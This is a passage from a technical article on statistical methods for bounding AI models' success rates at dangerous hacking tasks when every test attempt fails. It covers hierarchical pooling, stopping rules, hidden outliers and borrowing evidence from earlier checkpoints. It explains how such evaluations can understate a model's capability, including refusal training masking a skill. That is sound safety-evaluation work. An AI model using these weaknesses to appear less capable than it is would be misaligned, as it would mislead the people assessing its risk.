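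Schaeffer and colleagues checked results from 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts, and found the exponential decline on each one. The average declines more slowly because tasks with tiny success rates remain unsolved long after the others. The researchers also proved that, under mild conditions, the power law has exponent b if and only if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1). For a beta population, b equals the parameter a. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law, but its results fit the theory. The attacks succeeded on every harmful prompt within the budget, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the average's decline.

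Evaluators who have data with many attempts per task can estimate a, the parameter that matters most for a bound from zero successes. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted a beta distribution to pass@k results from mathematics and coding tasks. His typical values, converted from failure rates to success rates, are a = 0.35 and b between 2 and 20, which imply within-task correlations between 0.30 and 0.05.

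With these values as the prior for one hacking task, ten failures would give a 95% credible bound between 5.0% and 12.2%, depending on b, compared with 23.8% under the uniform prior. Some evidence supports the fitted prior, but it comes from mathematics and coding. Levi's fit also includes a separate parameter for tasks that an AI model may never solve.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested how well a beta-binomial model predicts the results of many attempts from a few. Their data contain 10,000 attempts at each of more than 100 problems in programming, mathematics and jailbreaking. In one comparison, they fitted each method to 10,000 attempts in total, at most about 100 per problem, and checked its predictions against the full data.

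The beta-binomial predictions were the closest. The most common earlier method, which extends a straight line on a log-log plot, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. A method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which groups the observed rates into bins before fitting a distribution, consistently underestimated pass@k for large k. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety case, but Kazdan and colleagues compare methods by mean squared error, which penalises errors of the same size equally in either direction.

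Their method also relies on maximum likelihood, so it would fail on the twelve hacking tasks in the same way as empirical Bayes. Even 10,000 attempts are too few to reliably measure success rates below 0.01%, so the data can't be used to test claims about such rates.

### Stopping a test early

When runs are expensive, evaluators want to stop as soon as the result is clear. Under a Bayesian stopping rule, they update the posterior after each attempt and stop when the credible bound falls below a threshold or when the budget runs out. Ji and colleagues used beta-binomial models in such a sequential design in 2021, according to Longjohn and colleagues.

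Suppose testing on a task stops once the 95% upper bound on the success rate falls to 5%, and every attempt fails. Testing stops after 58 failures under a uniform prior and after 40 under Beta(1, 19). If the prior puts half its weight on a success rate of exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly, testing stops after 10. Most of the reduction in attempts comes from the prior, so an optimistic prior both lowers the bound and prevents the attempts that might have shown the prior to be wrong.

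A stopping rule doesn't change the posterior if it depends only on the recorded results. Kazdan and colleagues show why this holds for their own rule, which uses past results to choose the next task. The rule multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't depend on the success rates, so the factor cancels in Bayes' theorem. Their argument assumes that attempts are independent and have a fixed success rate, so it doesn't cover attempts in which an AI model learns from its earlier failures. It also fails if evaluators stop because the transcripts suggest that the AI model is about to succeed, and then analyse only the counts of successes and failures.

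Confidence guarantees depend more on when evaluators stop testing. Suppose an AI model passes, meaning that evaluators conclude its success rate is below 5%, only if it fails 58 attempts in a row. A model with a true rate of 5% then passes 5.1% of the time. But suppose the evaluators continue after a success until the credible bound under the uniform prior falls below 5%. They can then stop after 58 attempts with no successes, 92 with one, 123 with two or 152 with three. This gives the same model four chances to pass by the 152nd attempt, and it does so 11% of the time. The posterior is still correct given the prior.

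Evaluators may also stop testing a task after a few failures. Three failures leave a 95% upper confidence bound of 63.2% on the success rate for that task, so a hierarchical model has to use evidence from other tasks to tighten it. The table shows how stopping early affects the 95% confidence bound on the population average. The bounds hold if all attempts fail, the tasks are drawn at random, and the evaluators know the within-task correlation.

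| Design | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, 10 attempts each | 2.5% | 8.3% | 22.1% |
| 12 tasks, 3 attempts each | 8.0% | 12.9% | 22.1% |
| 40 tasks, 3 attempts each | 2.5% | 4.0% | 7.2% |

Stopping after three attempts doesn't change the bound when the correlation is 1, but more than triples it when the correlation is zero. At any correlation above zero, using the saved attempts on new tasks is better than repeating the old ones, if evaluators can write 28 more tasks.

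Kazdan and colleagues recommend concentrating attempts on the tasks with the fewest successes instead of giving up on them early. Among those tasks, their rule assigns the next attempt to the one with the fewest attempts so far. In one simulation, an AI model succeeds in 30% of attempts at half the tasks and can never solve the others. Spreading attempts evenly left too few on the impossible tasks to distinguish them from very hard ones, so the predicted pass@k was too high. Concentrating on the impossible tasks corrected the estimate much faster. But when every attempt at every task fails, all the tasks are tied, so the rule spreads attempts evenly and has no advantage.

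### Testing the bounds themselves

The direct way to test an upper bound is to measure its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which it is at or above the true value. The simulation by Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the prior itself. A more demanding test fixes the true population and measures how often the evaluators' bound would be too low.

For the twelve hacking tasks, we can calculate part of this without a simulation. The previous section bounded the population average at about 13% with a uniform hyperprior on the average and the correlation, and at about 3.5% with a hyperprior that requires a and b to be at least 1. If the true average is just above one of these bounds, the bound is too low whenever all 120 attempts fail. The table shows how often that happens.

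| True within-task correlation | Error rate of the 3.5% bound | Error rate of the 13% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | below 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 5% | below 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 65% | 19% |

The 3.5% bound keeps its error rate within 5% only up to a correlation of about 0.1, and correlations on GAIA were at least three times as high. The 13% bound is safe for most of the GAIA range, but it fails if the AI model solves each task either always or never.

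A full simulation would also cover the other bounds that evaluators report. It would have four steps:

1. Choose many true populations, including some that the fitted model doesn't assume, such as one where the AI model always solves 2% of tasks and never solves the rest.
2. Draw twelve success rates from each population and simulate ten attempts at each task.
3. Fit the hierarchical model with the hyperprior that the evaluators would use in practice, and record the bounds on the average, on each tested task and on a new task.
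4. Count how often each bound is below the true value, separately for each population and for the records without any success.

Zero-success records need a separate count because they may be rare. If only 2% of the simulated records have no successes, a method could fail on all of them and still have 98% coverage overall.

Kazdan and colleagues' data would allow a similar test on real AI models. An evaluator could repeatedly draw 12 problems and ten attempts at each, keep the draws in which all 120 attempts failed, and compare the resulting bounds with the success rates over 10,000 attempts. Such draws need not be rare for weak AI models. In a population with Levi's a = 0.35 and b = 20, where the average success rate is 1.7%, 18% of draws would have no successes. The evaluator should check the bound for each problem as well as the bound on the average, because the bound on the average can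 hold in almost every draw even if the bound for the one problem that the AI model can solve is far too low.

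## Whether pooling hides the tasks that matter most

The main objection to pooling is that a pooled bound can make a model look safe when it is dangerous at one task. The harm a model can do may depend on the dangerous task it is best at, but pooling either reports an average over tasks or pulls each task's estimate toward that average.

How much the model's best task matters depends on the threat. An attacker who can choose among targets and notices when an attempt fails will end up using whatever works. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of attempts at one of the twelve hacking tasks and never at the others. Pass@k, which Kazdan and colleagues define as an average over tasks, is then 7.4% for ten attempts per task, but an attacker who knows which task to pick has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If an attack requires completing all twelve tasks, though, the hardest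 one limits it. And if thousands of people misuse the model on whatever problem they happen to have, the total harm depends on the average across tasks.

Many summaries of pooled evidence hide the tasks that matter most, but a hierarchical model need not. It produces a joint posterior for all twelve rates, so an analyst can calculate a bound on the highest one. How far to trust that bound depends on the model's assumptions about exceptional tasks.

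### Visible and unseen outliers

If success rates across a population of tasks follow a Beta(0.5, 24.5) distribution, their average is 2%. For a task with two successes in ten attempts, the shrinkage formula puts a weight of 25/35, or 71%, on that average, so the posterior mean is 7.1% instead of the observed 20%. The posterior probability that the task's true rate exceeds 20% is only 1%, compared with 62% under a uniform prior for this task alone.

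If the population distribution describes the tasks correctly, 7.1% is the right estimate, because on most tasks with two successes in ten attempts, the model will have been somewhat lucky. The estimate is far too low if this task differs in kind from the others, for example because the model saw a write-up of the exploit in training. Even then, evaluators can at least see that the model succeeded.

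The problem is worse when an outlier has no observed successes. A task with a true success rate of 20% still fails ten times in a row 10.7% of the time. When that happens, the same population gives it a 95% credible bound of 5.5%, about a quarter of the true rate. The counts don't distinguish this task from the other eleven, so no statistical method can identify it from the counts alone.

More attempts at each task can reveal an outlier that pooling might hide. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, evaluators need 14 attempts at a task with a 20% success rate, 59 at one with a 5% rate and 299 at one with a 1% rate. Because they don't know which of the twelve tasks is the outlier, they have to make that many attempts at every task, for a total of 168, 708 or 3,588 attempts.

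### The bound on the highest rate

With a separate uniform prior for each task, ten failures give every task a Beta(1, 11) posterior. The probability that all twelve rates are at or below u is

[1 − (1 − u)^11]^12.

Setting this to 0.95 gives the 39.1% bound on the highest rate from the first section, sixteen times the 2.5% from complete pooling.

The 39.1% bound comes from a strange prior, although it looks like the cautious choice. Before any test, twelve independent uniform distributions imply a 95% probability that the model succeeds at its best task more than 78% of the time. The bound also rises as the suite grows, reaching 50% with 100 tasks and ten failures at each, even though the model has failed 880 more times. The confidence bound on the highest rate stays at 25.9% for any number of tasks.

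A hierarchical model gives a figure between the two extremes. If the rates come from the Beta(0.5, 24.5) population, the 95% bound on the highest of the twelve is 11.2%, about twice the 5.5% bound on a single task. An analyst who pools can therefore still report a bound on the highest rate, and a safety case about an attacker who can choose targets should do so. But if one of the twelve tasks has a rate of 20% and all 120 attempts fail, the 11.2% bound is too low for that task, while the 25.9% bound still covers it.

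### Why a low average does not limit a campaign

An attacker rarely stops after one attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies campaigns in which an AI agent has a limited number of attempts to complete a chain of steps. A small example in the paper shows that low average rates do not guarantee a low risk for the campaign.

The example has two steps, and the agent keeps its progress after completing the first. A hidden factor, such as whether the attacker has found a prompt that draws out the skill, is fixed for the whole campaign. With probability r it is favourable and every attempt succeeds, and otherwise every attempt fails. If evaluators test each step separately and start a fresh campaign each time, they measure a success rate of r at both steps. Multiplying these rates gives a probability of r² that the agent completes the chain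 in two attempts. The true probability is r, because an agent that has passed the first step is certain to pass the second. For r = 2.5%, the true risk is 40 times the calculated one.

Ruling this out requires the limit on the success rate to hold after every history, including one in which the agent has just succeeded. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state this as a condition of their bounds and note that the test does not check it. Tests from fresh starts measure only the average success rate over histories.

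The hidden factor has the opposite effect on repeated attempts at a single step. If each attempt has a 2.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 92%. If the hidden factor alone determines the outcome, the chance stays at 2.5%, because the attempts all succeed or all fail together. So no single assumption about dependence is cautious for every kind of attack.

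The number of times the test draws the hidden factor also matters. In the running example, the evaluators used the same prompt and tools throughout, so if the prompt is the hidden factor, all 120 failures come from a single draw. The 95% upper confidence bound on the share of favourable prompts is then 95%.

Even without a hidden factor, the risk of a campaign depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 test by Phuong and colleagues in which two Gemini models each failed ten times at each of four milestones. The original report gave a credible bound of less than one in 2,700 for a single complete run. The reanalysis calculates how many attempts an agent could make with its overall chance of finishing still bounded at 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit is at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back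 to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

### The case for shrinking the highest result

The obvious alternative to pooling, taking the highest observed task rate at face value, exaggerates that task's true rate because the top-scoring task has usually also been lucky. If all twelve tasks had a true rate of 5%, the highest observed rate over ten attempts per task would average 18%. At least one task would have two or more successes 66% of the time, so evaluators who treated every such task as evidence of a new capability would mostly be reacting to chance.

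In a well-known baseball example, *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) used the batting averages of 18 players after 45 attempts each to predict their averages for the rest of the season. It applied an early form of partial pooling, developed by Charles Stein, that pulls every player's average toward the group average. The total squared error was less than a third of the error from using the raw averages. The eight players with the highest early averages all did worse over the rest of the season.

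In the Bayesian version of this defence, the posterior already accounts for the luck in the highest result. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that the posterior for a quantity is the same whether the analyst chose that quantity in advance or because it came out highest. If the prior is right, the analyst needs no further correction. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, agrees with the logic but shows how demanding it is to require the right prior.

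Senn considers a preclinical experiment in which the most active drug has an observed effect of 3 and the others average 1. If the analyst knows the population of effects completely, the estimate for the best drug is 2, however many drugs the experiment includes. He then supposes that the drugs belong to one chemical class with an unknown average. With 100 drugs and the same data, the estimate falls to about 1 if the analyst assumes that all drugs in a class are equally active, but it is 2 if the analyst assumes that half of the variation is within classes. The analyst can't estimate how much classes differ from an experiment on a single class, so this has to come from the prior. Senn calls this dependence on the prior "disturbing".

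For hacking tasks, the corresponding question is whether a success reflects something specific to one task or a general level of skill across all twelve. The defence of pooling therefore shows that raw maximums are bad estimates, but not that a particular hierarchical model shrinks them by the right amount.

### Limited translation

When there are enough quantities to estimate, Stein's method guarantees a lower expected total error than the raw averages, but not a lower expected error for each quantity. In his textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, Efron simulates ten quantities, of which nine lie between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth is 4. Pooling reduces the average squared error for each of the nine and lowers the total for all ten from 10.12 to 8.13, but it nearly doubles the error for the outlier, from 1.08 to 2.04. Efron describes the usual caution about such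 methods as a way to protect individual estimates from being made worse for the sake of the majority.

Roberto Clemente was the outlier among the baseball players, and Efron and Morris included him because they knew he was exceptionally good. His early average was .400, and pooling lowered it to .290. He averaged .346 for the rest of the season, so the raw figure was too high and the pooled figure too low by about the same amount. The two errors are equally bad for a prediction, but the pooled figure is worse as an upper limit on a danger because it is too low.

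Efron and Morris's remedy, the limited-translation estimator, applies the usual shrinkage but never moves an estimate more than a set distance from the observed value. In the version they examine most closely, the highest expected squared error for any one player falls from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw average, and the method keeps 80% of the overall benefit of pooling. The estimate for Clemente becomes .351, very close to the true value.

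The same rule can be applied to the task with two successes in ten. If the estimate may move by at most one standard error, which is 4.4 percentage points at the population's average rate of 2%, it falls from 20% to 15.6% instead of to 7.1%. This requires no extra attempts, but it makes the error larger for tasks whose successes really were luck.

But limited translation protects only outliers that have already appeared. Thurman Munson had the second-lowest early average, .178, and then the second-highest for the rest of the season, .316. Full pooling raised his estimate to .244, but limited translation raised it only to .218, so the safeguard made the error larger for a player whose early results had hidden his ability.

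When every recorded attempt at a set of tasks has failed, the true success rate on any of them may be well above the observed zero. Shrinkage toward the population average can only raise the estimates, and limiting shrinkage keeps them closer to zero. Evaluators who adopted the limit to be cautious would instead get lower estimates for every task.

### Small hospitals and omitted features

Pooling can also fail when it ignores something analysts know about the members of the population. The clearest example is a long dispute over Hospital Compare, a website where Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, reports death rates after heart attacks. About 15% of patients die within 30 days. Many hospitals treat only a few heart attacks a year, so their raw death rates mean little. At a hospital with ten patients and an average risk, there is an 18% chance that three or more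 would die.

Hospital Compare used a hierarchical model, which adjusted for patients' condition and pulled each small hospital toward the national average. The site described most hospitals as no different from that average. Patients could easily read this as a finding that small hospitals are about as safe as large ones.

Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, tested the model on the records of 208,157 patients and found that it significantly underestimated death rates at hospitals with few cases. Adding the number of cases to the model improved its predictions. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, confirmed the problem in later data on 4,289 hospitals. They considered whether the finding of average risk at small hospitals came from the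 data or from an assumption, and concluded that the finding was "a mistake".

Their reasoning applies to tests with few attempts. No single small hospital has enough patients to contradict the model's prediction for it, but when George and colleagues add up the predictions for all the small hospitals, the total is clearly too low. The model treated hospitals as exchangeable even though analysts already knew that hospitals with fewer cases tend to have higher death rates. It also pulled its estimates for those hospitals most strongly toward the average, because they had the least data.

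George and colleagues kept pooling but let the population average depend on a hospital's number of cases and on other features, such as its nursing staff and its ability to perform heart procedures. A small hospital's estimate then shrinks toward those of other small hospitals. Silber later wrote that Medicare had not changed its model much during a decade of such criticism.

An AI test suite can have the same flaw. Long, realistic tasks cost the most to run, so evaluators may attempt them three times instead of ten. Under the Beta(0.5, 24.5) population, this raises the weight on the population average from 71% to 89%. If the model also performs differently on these tasks than on the others, the pooled estimates are least reliable for the tasks that most resemble real attacks.

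Omitting a feature can hide a dangerous group even when every task gets ten attempts. Suppose three of the twelve tasks involve vulnerabilities with public write-ups, and the model succeeds at these 8% of the time and never at the other nine. The average success rate is 2%, below the pooled bound of 2.5%, and there is an 8% chance that all 120 attempts fail. The bound is correct for the average, but anyone who applies it to the three tasks with write-ups will underestimate the success rate by a factor of three. Thousands of deaths revealed the missing feature in the hospital dispute, but with no successes here, evaluators have to think of it themselves.

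### Populations with room for exceptions

One way to protect outliers is to use a population distribution with heavier tails, which makes extreme rates less rare. Suppose the tasks' log-odds of success follow either a normal distribution or a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, each with a median success rate of 1% and a scale of 1. Under both, about half of the tasks have rates between 0.5% and 2%. But a rate above 20% occurs in one task in 1,500 under the normal distribution and one in 61 under the t-distribution. In a suite of twelve tasks, the chance of at least one such task is 0.8% under the normal distribution and 18% under the t-distribution.

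The tails also determine how strongly a task with visible successes is pulled toward the average. With a normal population, the pull grows the further a task lies from the average. With a double-exponential population, it levels off, much as in limited translation. With a Cauchy population, whose tails are even heavier, it fades for extreme tasks, so their estimates depend mostly on their own results. Twelve tasks include too few extremes to show which tail is right, even when some attempts succeed.

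Cancer researchers face a similar choice in basket trials, which give one drug to patients with different types of cancer that share a genetic alteration. Each type forms a basket, often with few patients. Pooling the baskets helps if the alteration determines how patients respond, but it can hide a response in one basket if the type of cancer matters too. It can also make the drug look promising in a basket where nobody benefits.

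Statisticians designed exchangeability–nonexchangeability models, or EXNEX, for this situation. Each basket belongs to the shared population with some prior probability, and otherwise it is an exception with a prior of its own. The posterior combines the two possibilities according to how well each explains the basket's results. (Analysts use similar mixtures to discount older test data.)

The table applies this idea to the hacking tasks. Ordinary tasks follow the Beta(0.5, 24.5) population, which the calculation treats as known, and exceptions have a uniform prior. The columns differ in the prior probability that a task is an exception. The last row shows how many failures per task are needed to lower the bound on the highest rate to 11.2%, the value for a population without exceptions.

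| Prior probability that a task is an exception | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate for a task with 2 successes in 10 | 7.1% | 12.1% | 21.0% | 25.0% |
| 95% bound for one task with 10 failures | 5.5% | 5.7% | 8.4% | 23.8% |
| 95% bound on the highest of 12 rates, 10 failures each | 11.2% | 13.3% | 24.8% | 39.1% |
| Failures per task for a bound of 11.2% on the highest rate | 10 | 14 | 23 | 45 |

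Allowing a 10% chance that a task is an exception helps much more when the task has some successes than when it has none, which is when evaluators most need protection. Two successes in ten attempts raise the probability that the task is an exception from 10% to 28%, and allowing for exceptions moves the estimated success rate from 7.1% to 12.1%. Ten failures reduce that probability to 1.2%, because an exception with a uniform prior would usually have succeeded at least once, so the bound hardly changes.

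Evaluators get substantial protection only if they start with a high probability of exceptions, such as 50%. The bound on the highest rate is then 24.8%, close to the confidence bound. Getting it back to 11.2% takes 23 failures per task, or 156 more attempts for the suite, which may be feasible. But evaluators must choose the prior probability of an exception themselves, since they can't estimate how much tasks differ when no attempt has succeeded.

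### Grouping tasks by skill

If evaluators know which features matter, they can limit pooling to groups of similar tasks. A suite might contain three tasks each on web applications, cryptography, reverse engineering and network attacks. Pooling completely within a group gives 30 failures and a 95% confidence bound of 9.5% on the group's average rate, compared with 2.5% for the whole suite. The 9.5% bound also applies to the highest of the four group averages, because that group had 30 failures too.

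The number of attempts needed rises in proportion to the number of groups. A 2.5% bound for each of the four groups requires 120 failures per group, or 480 attempts instead of 120. With twelve groups of one task each, it requires 1,440. A hierarchical model with a level for groups can reduce this number by also pooling between groups, but then the bound depends again on an assumption about how much the groups differ, and one task within a group can still be an outlier.

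Software can also form the groups. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) clusters prompts with similar text, assumes one success rate per cluster and estimates the number of clusters from the data. In tests on four sets of adversarial prompts with two small language models, which produced both successes and failures, the method reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73%. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

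Their overall score gives each cluster equal weight, so a large cluster of near-duplicates no longer dominates it. The score is still an average, so evaluators concerned about the task the model does best would have to look at the posterior for each cluster.

A zero-success record causes a more serious problem for this method. Under the uniform priors that Llewellyn and colleagues use, the chance of n failures in a cluster is 1/(n + 1). The running example therefore has probability 1/121 if all twelve tasks form one cluster and 1/11^12 if each task has its own. The failures are 26 billion times more probable under a single cluster, a ratio that would outweigh almost any prior on the number of clusters. A method meant to keep different tasks apart would then pool them almost completely, just because the model had failed at all of them.

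Evaluators therefore have to group tasks using what they know about them, and they should do so before they see the results. Similar wording is a weak guide, because two tasks with nearly identical instructions may need different exploits, and tasks that look unrelated may depend on the same one.

### Checking the pooled model's predictions

Analysts usually look for hidden outliers with a posterior predictive check. They simulate many test records from the fitted model and compare some feature, such as the highest number of successes on any task, between the simulated records and the real one. If the real value is rare in the simulations, the model doesn't fit that feature of the data well.

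With ten attempts per task, such a check is weak. Under the Beta(0.5, 24.5) population, at least one of twelve tasks has two or more successes in 33% of simulated records, so the task with two successes in ten would not stand out. At least one task has three or more successes in 8% of records, and four or more in 1.6%. A check with a 5% cut-off would therefore flag a task only if it had at least four successes, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has only a 12% chance of reaching four in ten attempts. The chance of detecting such a task rises to 39% with 30 attempts per task and 73% with 100 (1,200 attempts across the suite).

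Checking predictions for groups of tasks instead of single tasks needs less data per task, as George and colleagues showed for hospitals. Evaluators could add up the predicted successes for all long tasks, or for all tasks with public write-ups, and compare each total with the actual number of successes. George and colleagues fitted their models to two years of records and checked them on the following six months, so a model could not do well just by fitting the data used to check it.

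However, neither kind of check can find an outlier in a zero-success record. The Beta(0.5, 24.5) population produces 120 failures 13% of the time, so the record doesn't contradict it, and a population with even lower rates fits better. The checks would give the same result on this record if one of the twelve tasks had a success rate of 20%. To learn whether web tasks and cryptography tasks belong in the same population, evaluators need models that sometimes succeed at them. They would then have to argue that the features separating the tasks for those models also separate them for the model that failed.

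## Borrowing evidence from other checkpoints and model families

Evaluators may have more data on an earlier checkpoint than on a new model. Suppose the new model failed a hacking task in all ten attempts, and the earlier checkpoint failed it in all 200 attempts. Under a uniform prior, counting the earlier failures in full lowers the 95% credible upper bound on the new model's success rate from 23.8% to 1.4%. How much those failures should count depends on how the two models compare at this task. Developers train new models to be better than old ones, so counting the failures in full may make the bound too low.

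### When one model's failures bound another's

Suppose model A is at least as likely as model B to succeed at a task. If A fails all 200 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1.5%. B's rate can't be higher than A's, so the bound also applies to B. B's failures don't bound A's rate, because A might succeed every time at a task that B can never do.

An older checkpoint is usually weaker than the new model, so its failures are the least informative evidence for an upper bound on the new model's capabilities. They would bound the new model only if it were no better than the older one at the task.

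The ordering has to hold at the task itself. A model with a higher average score can still be worse at a few tasks, and some common changes to a model make the order hard to establish:

- **Specialised fine-tuning.** A checkpoint that a developer fine-tuned on hacking exercises is probably at least as good at hacking as the general model, so its failures help to bound the general model. A checkpoint fine-tuned on medical records may have lost some of its hacking skill, and its failures at hacking tasks say little about any other version.
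- **New tools.** An agent can usually ignore a tool it doesn't need, so failures with a debugger are evidence about the same agent without one. Failures from before the agent had the debugger don't bound what it can do now.
- **More test-time compute.** A run that succeeds within a small budget would also succeed within a larger one, provided the agent works the same way up to that point. Failures at the large budget therefore bound the small budget. An agent that knows its budget may plan differently, which weakens the argument.
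- **Safety training.** Training a model to refuse can lower its measured success rate while leaving the skill in place. A new checkpoint may then score below an old one at dangerous tasks although it is more capable. An inability argument has to hold without safeguards, so the useful failures are those of the version without refusal training.

In each case, an upper bound based on the strongest version's failures also applies to the weaker versions. Evaluators who can run only one long series of attempts should use the version with the best tools, the largest budget and no refusals.

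### Counting an old failure as a fraction of a new one

The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, lets an analyst give old failures partial weight. As *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) explains, the analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1 and combines it with an initial prior. A power of 0 discards the old data, and a power of 1 gives old and new data the same weight.

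For 200 old failures and a weight w, the old likelihood (1 − p)^200 becomes (1 − p)^(200w), so each old failure counts as w of a new one. With a uniform initial prior and ten new failures, the posterior is Beta(1, 11 + 200w), and the 95% credible bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/(11 + 200w)).

This gives 23.8% at weight 0, 9.2% at weight 0.1 and 1.4% at weight 1.

The weight has a simple interpretation when success rates are low. Suppose the new model's rate p is at most k times the old model's. The old rate is then at least p/k, and the chance that all 210 attempts fail is at most

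(1 − p/k)^200 × (1 − p)^10.

Setting this product equal to 0.05 gives a confidence bound on p based on both records. For small p, the first factor is close to (1 − p)^(200/k), the factor given by a power prior with weight 1/k.

| New rate is at most this many times the old rate | 95% confidence bound | Matching weight | 95% credible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.5 | 2.7% |
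| 10 | 9.8% | 0.1 | 9.2% |
| 100 | 22.5% | 0.01 | 20.6% |
| No limit | 25.9% | 0 | 23.8% |

An evaluator who picks a weight of 0.5 as a compromise implicitly assumes that the new model is at most twice as likely to succeed as the old one. Even a weight of 0.1 is too high if the success rate has risen more than tenfold.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for the best weight when the aim is to predict the new data. For a single success rate and N old attempts, it is

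1/(2ND + 1),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the new rate predicts outcomes that follow the old one. If the rates are equal, D is zero and the old data should count in full. If they differ, the old data are never worth more than 1/(2D) new attempts, however many there are.

For an old rate of 1% and a new rate of 5%, the limit is about 20 attempts, and the 200 old failures are worth about 18. For an old rate of 0.1% and a new rate of 10%, even a million old attempts would be worth only about five. (Reznik's general formula is for large samples, so these are rough figures.)

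The formula requires both rates, which the evaluators don't know. Reznik argues that an order-of-magnitude estimate of D is enough, because doubling the weight reduces predictive accuracy only slightly. The same error has a larger effect on an upper bound. Doubling the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the bound from 9.2% to 5.7%.

Evaluators may also have results from several old checkpoints. The R package *hdbayes* (2025) lets them give each old data set its own weight. Small weights add up, though, and ten earlier checkpoints with 200 failures each, all at a weight of 0.1, lower the bound to 1.4%, the same as one such checkpoint at full weight. If the ten come from one training run and lack the same skill, their results are one finding counted ten times.

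### Why two zero-success records can't set the weight

Weighting old results by how closely they resemble the new ones can't work when neither model has succeeded.

With a uniform initial prior, the old failures at weight w lead to a Beta(1, 1 + 200w) prior for the new model. That prior predicts ten new failures with probability

(1 + 200w)/(11 + 200w),

which is 9% at weight 0, 68% at weight 0.1 and 95% at weight 1. The probability always rises with the weight, so an analyst who picks the weight by maximum likelihood will always pick 1. The calibrated power prior, which *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) describes, sets the weight from a measure of agreement between old and new data. Two records without a success have the same observed rate, so a measure that compares those rates finds no conflict.

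The models can still be very different. If the old one succeeds 0.1% of the time and the new one 10%, there is a 29% chance that all 210 attempts fail. The upper bound at full weight is then 1.4%, a seventh of the new model's true rate, and even a weight of 0.1 gives a bound slightly below the true rate. The new model's ten attempts are too few to reveal the error, because a model with a success rate just above 1.4% would fail all ten 87% of the time.

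The fully Bayesian approach is to put a prior on the weight itself, which gives what statisticians call a normalized power prior. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) shows that agreement between data sets hardly changes the weight's distribution. The paper compares two trials of the drug fidaxomicin against a form of diarrhoea, with almost identical rates of 71.5% and 70.9% in the patients who took it. The posterior for the weight stayed close to the uniform prior. Even if the estimates agree perfectly and the new trial grows without limit, the average weight rises only from 0.5 to 0.6.

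The result for success rates applies only when there are some successes, but a record with only failures behaves much the same way. With a uniform prior on the weight, the 210 failures raise the weight's average from 0.50 to 0.54. The credible bound on the new model's rate is about 4.2% and depends mostly on the choice of that uniform prior.

The most probable value of the weight is more misleading than the average. *ANPP* (2024) cites a proof that this value is close to 1 when the data sets agree and the prior doesn't favour low weights. In the hacking example it is exactly 1, although the weight's posterior is fairly flat over most of its range. An analyst who reported only that value would appear to have found that the old failures should count in full.

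Pawel and colleagues still recommend normalized power priors because a clear conflict can reduce the weight to almost zero. Evaluators get that protection only once the new model starts to succeed. Until then, they have to choose a fixed weight based on outside knowledge of how similar the models are, which is one of the alternatives Pawel and colleagues list.

### Modelling the difference between the models

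A power prior discounts the old data without describing how the two models differ. *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data* (2025) makes this criticism and points to commensurate priors, which date from 2011, as one response. In a simple version for success rates, the new model's log-odds equal the old model's plus a normally distributed difference with mean zero. The standard deviation of that difference represents how far apart the models might be.

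With a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the new model's odds of success are within a factor of 2.7 of the old model's about two-thirds of the time. If the old model failed all 200 attempts, the new model failed all ten, and the prior on the old model's success rate is uniform, the 95% upper bound on the new model's success rate is about 2.4%. Increasing the standard deviation to 2 raises the bound only to about 4%.

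These bounds are low because centring the difference on zero assumes that decline and improvement are equally likely. That assumption is usually wrong for successive checkpoints, though it may suit two hospitals or two clinical trials. Widening the distribution doesn't correct the error. If the analyst keeps the standard deviation at 1 but expects the odds to have risen tenfold, the bound rises from 2.4% to about 10%.

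A drift model builds in this expectation by assuming that the log-odds of success rise by a set amount at each new checkpoint, plus or minus some random variation. Suppose the rise is 1 and there is no random variation. Each checkpoint then multiplies the success rate by 2.7 while rates are low, so 200 failures count as 74 new ones if they come from the previous checkpoint, 27 if they come from two checkpoints back, and 1.3 if they come from five back. An endless series of old checkpoints with 200 failures each would be worth only about 116 new failures, so small weights can no longer add up without limit.

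Evaluators also need to estimate drift from evidence outside the record of failed attempts. A model's success rate might rise tenfold from each checkpoint to the next, from one in ten million at the first to one in a thousand at the fifth. If evaluators make 200 attempts at each checkpoint, there is an 80% chance that all 1,000 will fail, as they would if the model weren't improving. If the trend continues, the model will succeed in 10% of attempts two checkpoints later. Evaluators can estimate drift from easier tasks at which the checkpoints sometimes succeed, or from forecasts based on capability indices.

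### Mixing in a vague prior

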